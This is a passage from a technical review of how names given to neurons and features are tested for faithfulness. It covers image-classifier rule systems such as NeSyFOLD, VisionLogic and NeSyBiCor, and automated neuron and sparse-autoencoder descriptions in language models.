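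Yan and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data, and the errors shrank roughly as predicted as the number of images increased. Accuracy settled on its true value fastest, but even a precise estimate of accuracy can support a terrible name. In one simulation, the neuron was active on 5 per cent of images and the concept appeared in 0.1 per cent. The true accuracy was 95 per cent, although only 1.8 per cent of the activating images contained the concept.

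Yan and colleagues call this a guarantee of faithfulness, but it compares the chosen name only with the other candidates. If the best available name has an IoU of 0.05, the guarantee is only that the chosen name's IoU won't be much below 0.05. The assumption about random samples also matters for rule sets. NeSyFOLD chose names from a small set of labelled photographs, but the fifth rule in a rule set applies only to images that the first four didn't match, so a guarantee for the labelled photographs doesn't carry over to those images.

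### Does the name survive a change of images?

Yan and colleagues also measured how stable names are. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, draws images at random from the original collection, with replacement, to make a new collection of the same size, so some images appear several times and others not at all. It names the neuron again using the new collection. After 100 rounds, it counts how often it chose each name and lists the most frequent ones until they account for at least 95 rounds. A neuron might get the list "bed, duvet, pillow".

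Unlike a joined name such as `cabinets1_door1`, this list contains competing descriptions of what the neuron detects. It doesn't mean that the neuron detects all of them.

Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The table gives averages.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt |
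|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection: rounds won by the top name (%) | 79.2 | 91.3 | 27.8 |
| Network Dissection: names needed to cover 90% of rounds | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect: rounds won by the top name (%) | 66.9 | 51.2 | 53.7 |
| CLIP-Dissect: names needed to cover 90% of rounds | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

On ConvNeXt, Network Dissection's most frequent name was chosen in just over a quarter of the rounds. Someone who ran the program once and used the name in a rule would not know that a slightly different set of photographs would probably have produced another name. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the location of each response. The ConvNeXt result suggests that using location isn't generally enough to make the names stable.

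Checking stability takes little extra computation, because the network has to process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 rounds added about 30 per cent to the running time.

Unstable names aren't always a serious problem. When Yan and colleagues varied the number of images, one neuron's names included "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture". A change from "python" to "reptiles" would matter much less than a change to "sculpture", but the percentages count all changes equally. A stable name can also be wrong. NeSyFOLD's formula might produce "wall" in all 100 rounds only because every new collection contains large walls.

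There is a second guarantee, about the chance that the list contains the right name. It assumes that the right name is among the candidates and that its true score beats every other by at least some amount *Δ*. If 95 of 100 rounds chose a name on the list, the guaranteed chance is the probability of at most four errors in 100 rounds, where *p* is an upper limit on the chance of an error in each round. (The appendix prints the formula with *p* and 1 − *p* exchanged, which would make the guarantee useless when errors are rare.)

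The result depends heavily on the lead, *Δ*. With accuracy as the score, 1,000 names and 10,000 images, a lead of 0.05 makes *p* less than 0.01, and the guaranteed chance is about 99.9 per cent. With a lead of 0.04, *p* rises to 0.67 and the guaranteed chance is practically zero. Nobody knows the true lead in advance. The calculation also treats the 100 rounds as independent, although they all reuse the same images. If the wrong name happens to score higher on the original collection, it will score higher in most of the rounds too.

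### What a high score leaves open

Yan and colleagues motivate their work with a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. One of its neurons responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images, though it seems to detect cloudy areas in the lungs. If the vocabulary consists of medical terms, "hospital marking" isn't a candidate, so the second guarantee doesn't apply. The first ensures only that the name will be nearly as good as the best medical term. More X-rays from the same hospital would make the wrong name look more certain.

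A high correlation doesn't show whether a neuron responds to a bathtub or to the tiled bathroom that usually surrounds it. To distinguish the two, *LINE* (2026) uses an image generator to remove only the named object from a photograph. When the generator removed a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another, the activations of the neurons with those names fell nearly to zero. Two examples don't establish how often the names are right, but they are better evidence than a high correlation that the named object affected the activation.

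All of these scores concern what activates a neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the effect of that activation on the network's output as a separate and equally important question. Filter 54 could detect bathtubs perfectly but have no effect on the network's later layers, which might instead use another filter that responds to tiles. A rule containing `bathtub(X)` would then describe the filter correctly but give the wrong reason why the original network chose "bathroom". Testing for this would require changing the filter's activation and checking whether the network's answer changes.

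## Testing names by changing the network: VisionLogic and NeSyBiCor

A filter can be active on nearly every image that contains a concept without responding to the concept itself. Suppose a filter responds only to tiles, but researchers name it "bathtub". Of their 1,000 photographs, 190 show both tiles and a bathtub, 10 show only tiles, 10 show only a bathtub and 790 show neither. The name "bathtub" has 95 per cent precision and recall, and its correlation with the filter's activity is 0.94, even though bathtubs never activate the filter.

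An intervention can reveal the mistake because it changes one thing in the picture and leaves the rest unchanged. The table gives the results for a photograph of both tiles and a bathtub.

| Change to the photograph | Filter that responds to tiles | Filter that responds to bathtubs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove only the bathtub | Stays active | Becomes inactive |
| Remove only the tiles | Becomes inactive | Stays active |
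| Remove both | Becomes inactive | Becomes inactive |

The case in the last row often happens by accident, because a rectangle around a bathtub usually includes some of the tiles behind it. Someone who blanks out the rectangle will see the tile filter switch off and may conclude that the filter detects bathtubs.

### How VisionLogic builds its rules

*Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses such interventions in a system called VisionLogic. VisionLogic works on both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and derives its predicates from the neurons that feed the network's final layer.

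That layer scores each class by multiplying every neuron's activation by a weight and adding the results. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a weight of 2 for "fox" adds 6 to the fox score. The neuron's direct effect on the output is therefore easy to calculate, whereas the effect of a filter deeper in the network is much harder to work out.

VisionLogic turns a neuron into a predicate by setting a threshold on its activation. It first finds the class that the neuron represents best, based on how the neuron's contribution ranks among those of all the neurons. It then takes the correctly classified images of that class on which the neuron contributed the most, and uses the lowest activation among them as the threshold. If the activations were 5.1, 4.8 and 0.9, the threshold would be 0.9, so a single image with a weak activation can make the predicate true of many more images.

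The rule for one image joins all its active predicates with "and", as in "beak and claw, therefore bird". It has no negated conditions, so a name only has to be right when its neuron is active. For a whole class, VisionLogic ranks the predicates by how often they occur, because joining the combinations from all the training images with "or" would produce a rule that fits new images poorly. To classify a new image, the system considers only classes whose lists contain every predicate active on that image, and chooses the class with the best average rank for those predicates. If the active predicates rank first and third for "jay" but fourth and tenth for "vulture", the averages are 2 and 7, and the system chooses "jay".

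Geng and colleagues tested VisionLogic on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Agreement in the table is the same measure as fidelity.

| Network | Network's accuracy (%) | VisionLogic's accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Predicates per image | Predicates per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 57.8 | 62.2 | 9 | 567 |
| ConvNeXt | 83.8 | 67.3 | 72.1 | 34 | 825 |
| ViT-B | 81.1 | 65.0 | 70.5 | 43 | 1,077 |
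| Swin-T | 81.5 | 64.6 | 69.7 | 54 | 1,227 |

Classifying images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes is far harder than telling bathrooms from bedrooms, but the rules' predictions still differ from the network's on more than a quarter of the images. For ConvNeXt, Geng and colleagues also report a corrected accuracy of 80.3 per cent, which counts only the images whose true class was a candidate. Selecting those images requires already knowing the right answers. Geng and colleagues describe the corrected results as better than the network's own, but they are better only on the looser measure that accepts the right class anywhere in the top five (97.2 compared with 96.9 per cent).

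### From a predicate to a region

To find out what a predicate responds to, VisionLogic fills a rectangle in the image with random noise and runs the network again. If the predicate becomes false, something in the rectangle was necessary for it. The system adjusts the rectangle over several trials and keeps the smallest one that makes the predicate false. It then keeps only that rectangle and replaces the rest of the image with noise. If the predicate is still true, the rectangle was also sufficient. Geng and colleagues call this causal validation. Human annotators then trace the relevant part of each rectangle more closely, compare the regions from several images and decide what concept they share.

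A weakness of the reversed test is that a predicate might stay true because of the noise around the rectangle. Another experiment by Geng and colleagues suggests that noise can activate predicates. They added Gaussian noise to 1,000 images in a way that made ResNet-50 misclassify them, and attributed 921 of the errors mainly to predicates of other classes that had become active. Running the network on noise alone would show how often noise makes a predicate true.

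Necessity is also easier to demonstrate than it sounds. In a later version of the paper, the system blurs the region instead of filling it with noise. It builds each region from the neuron's heatmaps, starting with the strongest responses and adding weaker ones until the predicate switches off. On 100 images, this switched off 116 of ResNet-50's 129 predicates. But the median successful region covered 46 per cent of the image, and randomly placed rectangles of about the same size switched off 105 of the 129.

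This comparison is a valuable control and supports the heatmaps, which succeeded somewhat more often and with smaller regions. It also means that switching off a predicate is weak evidence about any particular object. A rectangle that covers half a photograph will often include the object, much of its surroundings and several other things that might matter. The results for the vision transformer are more informative, because the successful regions had a median size of 24 per cent of the image.

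The threshold also affects the result, because a region passes if the activation falls below the threshold, however small the fall. With a threshold of 4, a region that lowers the activation from 4.1 to 3.9 passes, while one that lowers it from 30 to 5 fails, even though it accounted for most of the response. Reporting how far the activation falls for each region would distinguish these cases.

Blurring and noise also produce pictures unlike any in the training data. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a blur can leave important cues in place or create artefacts at its edges. The network may therefore react to a grey patch, and researchers may wrongly attribute that reaction to a missing bathtub.

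### What the region leaves undecided

Even a perfect test of the region would not show that its name is correct. A rectangle that contains a bathtub and some tiles can pass both tests, but if an annotator names it "bathtub", that name is a guess that neither test checks.

The later version may encourage such guesses. To make the regions easier to interpret, it uses a separate program to find the photograph's foreground, then highlights only the part of each region that lies in the foreground. In a bathroom, this would probably highlight the bathtub and leave out the tiles. Geng and colleagues do not repeat the blurring test on the highlighted part, because the relevant cue might lie outside it. They also show the full rectangles, which anyone choosing a name should look at.

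Geng and colleagues found that predicate 1878 in ResNet-50 switches off when they cover a fox's ears, but also when they cover the top of a church. They suggest that the triangular shape is the reason. An annotator who saw only foxes would have named the predicate "fox's ears", with good causal evidence from every photograph, and the name would still have been too narrow.

Removing the ears can't show whether "pointed shape" or "ears" is the better name, because it removes the pointed shape too. To tell them apart, someone would need to keep the ears but change their shape, perhaps by editing the photograph to round them off, and then try other pointed things such as tents.

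Moving a region instead of deleting it can also show whether a predicate depends on position. Predicate 170, another detector for fox's ears, stayed active when Geng and colleagues moved the ears to other parts of the picture. Predicate 1916, which responds to a squirrel's tail, switched off when they moved the tail away from its original position, a dependence that a reader would not guess from seeing "squirrel's tail" in a rule.

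The most influential predicates often cannot be named after a part. For the church class, the top-ranked predicate in ResNet-50 stayed active when the researchers covered any single part of the building, and switched off only when they covered the whole church. Few other classes share such predicates, so "church" is probably the best name. But the rule would then do little more than restate the class, as with NeSyViT's neurons. The later version also reports that on a typical image, one ResNet-50 neuron contributes enough to put the predicted class ahead of all the others.

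Whole-object predicates may also explain VisionLogic's good results at locating objects. On 2,000 images, 53.6 per cent of its predictions had the right class and a rectangle that overlapped well with one a person had drawn around the object. The best of three established heatmap methods reached 49.9 per cent. But a rectangle drawn exactly around a fox's ears would count as a failure, so this measure can't be used to check whether a predicate named "ears" is accurate.

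### Predicting what the network will do

The later version reports an experiment with people recruited online. They studied images together with the network's predictions, then predicted its answers for new images without explanations, so their scores depended on what the network did. During training, some participants saw VisionLogic's explanations, some saw those of two other methods, ACE and CRAFT, and a control group saw none. There was also a baseline group.

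VisionLogic had a clear benefit over seeing no explanation in only one of the three tasks. In that task, which used huskies and wolves and had 161 participants, the VisionLogic group's scores differed significantly from those of all four other groups (p = 0.0004 against the control group, which saw no explanation). With otters and beavers, they differed significantly from the ACE and CRAFT groups but not from the control group (p = 0.15). With two species of fox, no two groups differed significantly.

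The explanations in this experiment marked regions of the training images with rectangles. The results are evidence about whether the regions help people, and they would have been the same if a region had been given the wrong name.

### NeSyBiCor: retraining a network by name

Names matter more when someone uses them to decide how to change a network. *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues, 2024) presents NeSyBiCor, a system that uses names this way. It starts with a NeSyFOLD rule set, whose names come from labelled image regions. A person reads the rules and lists the concepts that the network should and should not use for each class. For desert roads, the researchers marked "sky" and "building" as undesired and "ground", "sand" and "desert" as desired. For bathrooms, they marked "wall" and "floor" as undesired and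 "sink" and "toilet" as desired.

The program then translates each word into a concept vector, a list of numbers the network can use. For "sky", it finds every filter that has "sky" in its name and counts in favour of a desert road. For each of these filters, the program takes the ten training images that activate the filter most, writes out each image's feature map as a list of numbers and averages the ten lists. It then averages the results across all the "sky" filters to get the concept vector for "sky".

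Retraining adds a new loss to the usual one for classification. For each image and each filter, it compares the filter's feature map, *r*, with the vector of every undesired concept, *b*, and every desired concept, *g*:

0.05 × Σ cos(*r*, *b*) − 0.001 × Σ cos(*r*, *g*)

Here cos is the cosine similarity that NeSyFOLD-G uses to find filters that respond in the same places. Retraining lowers the sum of these amounts over all images and filters, which pushes filters away from undesired vectors and, with a fiftieth of the weight, towards desired ones. It takes 50 passes through the training images. Every five passes, the program extracts and names a new rule set, calculates new concept vectors and averages them with the old ones, in case other filters have started to detect the sky.

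This loss compares where filters respond, which is not the same as what they detect. Suppose each feature map has only four positions:

| Filter | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Similarity to the "sky" vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average "sky" filter | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Filter responding to roofs | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Filter responding to sky reflected in a lake | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

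The loss penalises the roof filter as much as a real sky filter and does not penalise the reflected sky. A weaker response would not reduce the roof filter's penalty, because the cosine does not depend on the overall size of the numbers. Real feature maps have many more positions, and the sky's outline varies from photo to photo, but averaging ten maps blurs these outlines into something like "the upper part of the image".

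### The rules before and after

The clearest example has two classes, desert roads and streets. In the original rule set, the second rule used `sky1` to classify an image as a desert road. After retraining, the rule set had no "sky" predicate, and the only positive condition for desert roads was `ground1_road1`. The number of conditions fell from ten to four, and accuracy stayed at 0.97.

Padalkar and colleagues repeated the experiment on six groups of classes. "Undesired" in the table is the share of classified training images whose decision involved a predicate with an undesired name.

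| Classes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Size before | Size after | Undesired before | Undesired after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, street | 0.97 | 0.97 | 10 | 4 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Bathroom, bedroom | 0.92 | 0.93 | 23 | 6 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Desert road, highway | 0.86 | 0.86 | 27 | 6 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 0.91 | 0.93 | 23 | 9 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 0.79 | 0.74 | 51 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
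| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 0.86 | 0.78 | 41 | 11 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.87 | 29 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

The rule sets became about 65 per cent smaller and average accuracy fell only slightly, but average fidelity fell from 0.90 to 0.83. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that a network with lower accuracy on these photographs might do better on photographs from another source, but they did not test this.

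Part of the fall in undesired predicates may come from the shorter rules. Suppose each condition has a 10 per cent chance of having an undesired name. A decision with six conditions will then include at least one such name 47 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a decision with two. A fair comparison would be to retrain the network for just as long, replacing the concept vectors with those of randomly chosen filters, and measure how far the undesired share falls.

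The average share of images with a desired predicate rose from 0.49 to 0.66, but this figure depends partly on the share with an undesired one. Padalkar and colleagues looked for a desired predicate only if an image's decision involved no undesired one. An image whose decision involved both "sky" and "ground" was therefore counted as undesired at first and as desired once "sky" disappeared, even though "ground" had been there all along.

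### Acting on a wrong name

All the figures for desired and undesired concepts depend on NeSyFOLD's names. The names determine which filters go into the concept vectors and whether the new rule set counts as an improvement.

Suppose the filter called `wall1` in a rule for bathrooms actually detects tiles, as Padalkar and Gupta suspected of filters with that name. Someone who marks "wall" as undesired, thinking it is irrelevant background, will push the network away from one of the best signs of a bathroom when it is retrained. The new rule set may contain no "wall" predicate and look more sensible. Padalkar and colleagues warn that accuracy may suffer if a person marks an essential concept as undesired, such as "bed" for bedrooms, and a wrong name can lead someone to do this unknowingly. The fall in accuracy for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens would fit this explanation, though the researchers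 suggest that a network with three classes might also be harder to retrain.

A wrong name can also preserve a bias. For example, the naming algorithm might call a sky filter "ground" because the visible region extends below the horizon. "Ground" is a desired concept for desert roads, so the loss would encourage other filters to respond in the same places. The sky filter may remain after retraining, and every desert road it helps to classify would count as a success.

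Repeating the naming every five passes gives little protection. If each new vector is averaged equally with the old one, the original vector makes up only 3 per cent of the average after five rounds. The retraining then mostly follows whichever filters the algorithm has named "sky" most recently. The program also calculates no vector for a name that no filter in the rule set has, so marking "sand" as desired has no effect if the algorithm labels every sand filter "ground".

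A similar problem arose in the new rule set for desert roads and streets. Padalkar and colleagues write that `sand1_road1` would be a better name for `ground1_road1`, but that the labels in the photographs did not allow it. They noticed the poor fit because they looked beyond the name, and they suggest naming such filters by hand, as Townsend and colleagues did.

In a short workshop version, Padalkar and colleagues conclude from the new rules that few or none of the filters still detect skies or buildings. But the new rule set uses only four of the 512 filters in the network's last convolutional layer. FOLD-SE-M leaves out any filter it doesn't need to separate the classes, even one that detects the sky.

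The names in the new rules might change even if the network still depended on the sky. The loss discourages responses in the upper part of the image, and if a filter's response moves below the horizon, the naming algorithm will name the filter after the ground or the road. But each position in this network's last feature map covers a patch up to 196 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image, so a response just below the horizon can still depend on the sky above it.

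### A check that does not use the names

An independent check would change the sky itself. Someone could take 1,000 photographs of desert roads in which people have outlined the sky, replace it with the sky from street photographs and count how many class labels change, both before and after retraining. These are three possible results:

| Labels that change before retraining | Labels that change after retraining | Conclusion |
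|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | The network relied on the sky, and retraining largely corrected this |
| 300 | 290 | The network still relies on the sky, whatever the rules are called |
| 10 | 10 | There was little reliance on the sky to correct |

The outlines come from people who labelled the photographs, so the test doesn't depend on any filter's name. Running it on the rule set as well would show whether `sky1` was the right name to begin with. If the predicate stays active however the sky is edited, it must be responding to something else. The researchers would also need to edit similarly sized areas of the ground, since pasting in any new region can leave visible edges that affect the network.

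Photographs from a different source would be a useful second check, especially ones of desert roads under skies typical of street scenes. Higher accuracy on these would support the claim that the retrained network is more robust, even if nobody could say which filter was responsible.

### Other filters can carry the same information

Changing one filter or neuron at a time can fail to show that a network depends on a feature, because several of them may detect it. Geng and colleagues found that predicates 1878 and 170 both responded to a fox's ears. Suppose each one's neuron contributes 5 points to the score for "fox", all the other neurons together contribute 8, and the next-best class has 12. Switching off either ear neuron lowers the "fox" score from 18 to 13, still above 12, so testing them one at a time would suggest that the network doesn't need the ears. Switching off both lowers the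 score to 8, and the label changes.

Retraining has a similar problem, because information about the sky can move to a filter that the rule set doesn't use. NeSyBiCor looks for new "sky" filters as it goes along, but only among those in the latest rule set. For desert roads and highways, the final rules agreed with the retrained network on only 77 per cent of images, so the network must have been using something else on many of the others. Editing the sky in the photographs could still reveal a dependence on the sky, since the edit affects every filter.

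## Names for neurons in language models

Names for neurons in language models, like names for image filters, may not accurately describe what the neurons respond to. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron produces a number for every token. To name a neuron, researchers collect the passages where its numbers are highest, mark the tokens it responded to, and have a second language model describe what they have in common. The result is usually a phrase or sentence, such as "years, specifically four-digit years".

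In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. To score a description, they had GPT-4 use it to guess the neuron's activation on each token of some passages. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. About 1,700 descriptions, or 0.6 per cent, scored at least 0.8.

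Each score came from only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* how a bad description can score well. A neuron might respond only to "2000" but have the description "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance that at least one of the five will is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent, so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

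### All and only the strings described

Huang and colleagues tested whether a neuron activates on every string that fits its description and on nothing else. They picked 300 neurons at random from the 1,700 with the best scores. For each, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the description.

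On average, recall was 0.64 and precision 0.50. (Huang and colleagues use the two terms the other way round.) The average F1-score was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons, so the descriptions do contain information. Precision was measured on a mixture of the two sets of sentences and could differ on ordinary text. Within this group, descriptions with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1-scores (the correlation was −0.1). All the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that would weaken any correlation, but the score still did not help in choosing among the best descriptions.

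The errors were often systematic. The neuron described as "days of the week" missed days that did not follow the word "on", and it activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". Another neuron, described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to words such as "major" and "enormous". Someone who relied on this description could mistake a passage about a huge change for one about a small change. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions with false alarms and found at least six that involved opposites. In most of the other cases, the neuron responded to something coherent but unrelated to its description, as a polysemantic neuron would.

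### Whether the model uses the neuron

Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect what the model writes by swapping activations between two runs of the model. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, copying its value from the first run into the second should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

They grouped neurons with similar descriptions, because a model may spread a concept over many neurons. The groups, which included numbers, verbs and locations, covered about 80,000 descriptions. In each layer, they ranked the neurons by the score of the relevant description and swapped the top few per cent, then increasing shares. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons and with neurons whose activations closely followed the concept in the test sentences.

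On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing them by descriptions about numbers worked somewhat better, but still far worse than choosing them by their activations. Choosing by activations had the advantage of using the test sentences themselves, but its results show that there were effects to find. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough.

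### Features from sparse autoencoders

These results are about descriptions that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for an old model. Much of the later work describes features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on a language model's activations. It converts a list of activations, *x*, into a much longer list of features, *f*, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) sets out, training minimises:

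‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ |*fᵢ*|

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in *x̂*, and the second penalises active features, so that only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will then respond to one thing, even where the neurons respond to several.

A feature that responds to one thing can still get a bad description. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) examined a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described as "belt". Real passages that activated the feature contained the word, so the description had high purity, a form of precision averaged over many thresholds. But new sentences about belts, written by a language model, did not reliably activate it. ERIC's "grass" filter, named after pictures of grassy deserts, may have the same problem.

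Puri and colleagues also checked descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. The 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average at predicting what activates the neuron, and their purity was worse than average. So even for these newer descriptions, a high simulation score was weak evidence of faithfulness.

Descriptions based on activating text can also miss what a feature does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that activates on passages about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The name "business competition" describes only what activates the feature, and "war" describes only its effect on the output.

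The researchers tested each description against the feature's inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model under study continued phrases such as "I think". A judge model then had to identify the resulting texts among three sets using only the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

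For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on activating text passed the input test about 57 per cent of the time and the output test 49 per cent. Descriptions based on the words that a feature promotes passed the output test 56.5 per cent of the time. Descriptions based on both kinds of evidence passed each test about two-thirds of the time. These results are modest, given how easy the input test is.

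Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear connection for 13. For the rest, either one description was more general than the other or the two described different aspects of the feature.

An accurate description may also fit many other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined labels that experts had written for 722 features in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" described 101 features in 18 layers. On average, knowing a feature's label narrowed the possibilities to the equivalent of about seven equally likely features, and also knowing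 the layer would narrow them further.

NeSyFOLD's 15 "building" filters have the same problem. Ordinary scores can't detect it, because they compare a description with one feature at a time. McCann proposes taking two features that are often active together and finding passages that activate only one of them. A judge model would then use a feature's description to pick out the passages that activate it. If both features were described as "plural nouns", its choices would be no better than chance. McCann has not yet run this test. The labels averaged only three words, so longer descriptions might do better.

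A more basic reason to distrust the scores comes from Heap and colleagues, whom McCann cites. They found that descriptions score about as well for autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing, as for those trained on a real one.

### A word or a sentence

A sentence can include conditions that a single word leaves out. The description "days of the week, but only after the word 'on'" would have prevented many of the errors that Huang and colleagues found. Some of the experts' labels in McCann's data came with notes such as "mainly in PPs, object position", and someone who sees only "plural nouns" would not know about that condition.

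But the extra words can also make a description harder to prove wrong. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron's description is "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether a passage about pasta counts. It is also unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. A lenient judge could accept almost any food as related to pizza, which would make the description's precision look excellent. The instructions for filtering descriptions in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) still warn the judge model about phrases such as "things" and "important words".

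A test may also leave part of a description unchecked. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a method in which one model describes an activation and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. A good reconstruction means that the description contained enough information to identify the activation, but not that every claim in the description is true.

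*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes features in a small formal language instead of sentences. `[:symbol X:]` matches an exact string, `[:lexeme X:]` matches any form of a word, and `[:field X:]` matches anything in a category. A feature that responds to times such as "7 p.m." becomes `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. These descriptions were about as accurate as sentences and more stable. When the researchers generated a description again from different activating passages, it was identical 34 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent or less for sentences.

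Boggust and colleagues then gave descriptions of 12 features to 24 AI experts, who wrote three phrases that should activate each feature and one similar phrase that should not. The researchers scored the phrases by the feature's actual response to them, which the experiments on named predicates in rules had not done. The formal descriptions did at least as well as sentences for nine of the 12 features. One participant took a sentence about hours "in the 'p.m.' format" to mean any time in the evening, and left out the "p.m." required to activate the feature.

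The sentence descriptions did better when the formal description was too short. `[:field days of the week:]` led many people to write just "Monday", which barely activated the feature, while "days of the week indicating specific events" led them to write longer phrases that worked. The study covers too few features to show which format is better in general. It also doesn't measure the harm done by a wrong description, because both descriptions of every feature were accurate.

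### Predicates that a computer can check

With the formal language, someone still has to decide what belongs in a category such as "musician". *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) avoids this by using predicates that a program can check, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". The truth of such a predicate depends only on the input, unlike that of `bathtub(X)`. The researchers then look for neurons to connect with it.

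Their system, MechaRule, has four stages. They tested it mainly on sums such as "17 + 25 =", with numbers up to 299:

1. A language model compares sums that the model under study got right with sums that it got wrong, and proposes tests that might separate them. The researchers add a few of their own and discard any that are ambiguous or that a program can't run. An algorithm then combines the tests into rules that predict when the answer will be right.
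2. To save time, the system selects a small, varied sample of sums and uses a fast approximation to shortlist neurons that might affect the answers.
3. It switches off whole groups of neurons by setting them to their average values. If a group changes too few answers, the system discards it. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tries again, until it reaches single neurons that each change about 20 per cent of the answers or more, either where the first-stage rule applies or where it doesn't.
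4. For each of these neurons, it learns a rule that predicts on which sums switching the neuron off will change the answer.

A "neuron" here is one of the numbers that a block of the network outputs. The final rule describes when the neuron matters, which can differ from when it is active. A neuron might be active on every sum but affect the model's answer only on sums where the model was close to making a mistake.

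Sovrano and colleagues scored each rule with the Matthews coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two lists of ones and zeros, and counted scores of at least 0.70 as high quality. A rule that meets this threshold can still be wrong for 24 per cent of the sums it picks. For example, if switching off a neuron changes the answers to 200 of 1,000 sums, and the rule picks 200 sums of which 152 are among those changed, the coefficient is exactly 0.70.

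| Model | Sums answered correctly (%) | Neurons found | High-quality rules, new sums | High-quality rules, all sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8 | 135 | 114 | 41 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2 | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0 | 310 | 115 | 224 |

In all three models, every correct answer depended on at least one of these neurons, meaning that switching off that neuron alone made the answer wrong. This means little for GPT-J because it got only 2 per cent of the sums right.

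Qwen2-7B has far fewer high-quality rules in the last column, where the system chose and scored the rules on the same sums, than on new sums. This is odd, because reusing the sums should make good scores easier to get. The score on new sums may therefore be unstable, perhaps because some neurons change few answers there.

Sovrano and colleagues also repeated the search with fake first-stage rules, made by shuffling the right and wrong answers. Over all six main runs, three of them on a second task, the number of high-quality rules on new examples fell from 399 to 124. With no first-stage rules, it was 342. Bad rules evidently hurt the search, but good ones helped only moderately. This control doesn't measure how many of the final rules are false, because the system still learned those from real changes in the answers. The researchers could measure that by shuffling the changed and unchanged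 answers in the fourth stage and counting how many rules still scored 0.70.

The search also misses neurons. In one comparison, testing every shortlisted neuron individually on sums that Qwen2-7B had answered correctly found 160 that mattered. MechaRule had found 120 of them, including all 48 of the strongest. On sums that the model had got wrong, MechaRule found only 11 of the 168 neurons that could correct an answer. Any neuron left off the shortlist would be missing from both counts.

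Some of the links between predicates and neurons may also depend on how the neurons are switched off. When Sovrano and colleagues replaced each value with the nearest one the neuron had produced, instead of the exact average, the number of Qwen2-7B neurons with a rule fell from 135 to 50.

Even a perfect score can leave the link between a name and a neuron uncertain. For additions of numbers up to 299, "the result is at least 100" and "the result has three digits" are true of exactly the same sums, since no result exceeds 598. Both predicates are precise, but data from these sums cannot show which one describes when the neuron matters. Sums with larger results would distinguish them, because 1,200 is at least 100 but has four digits.

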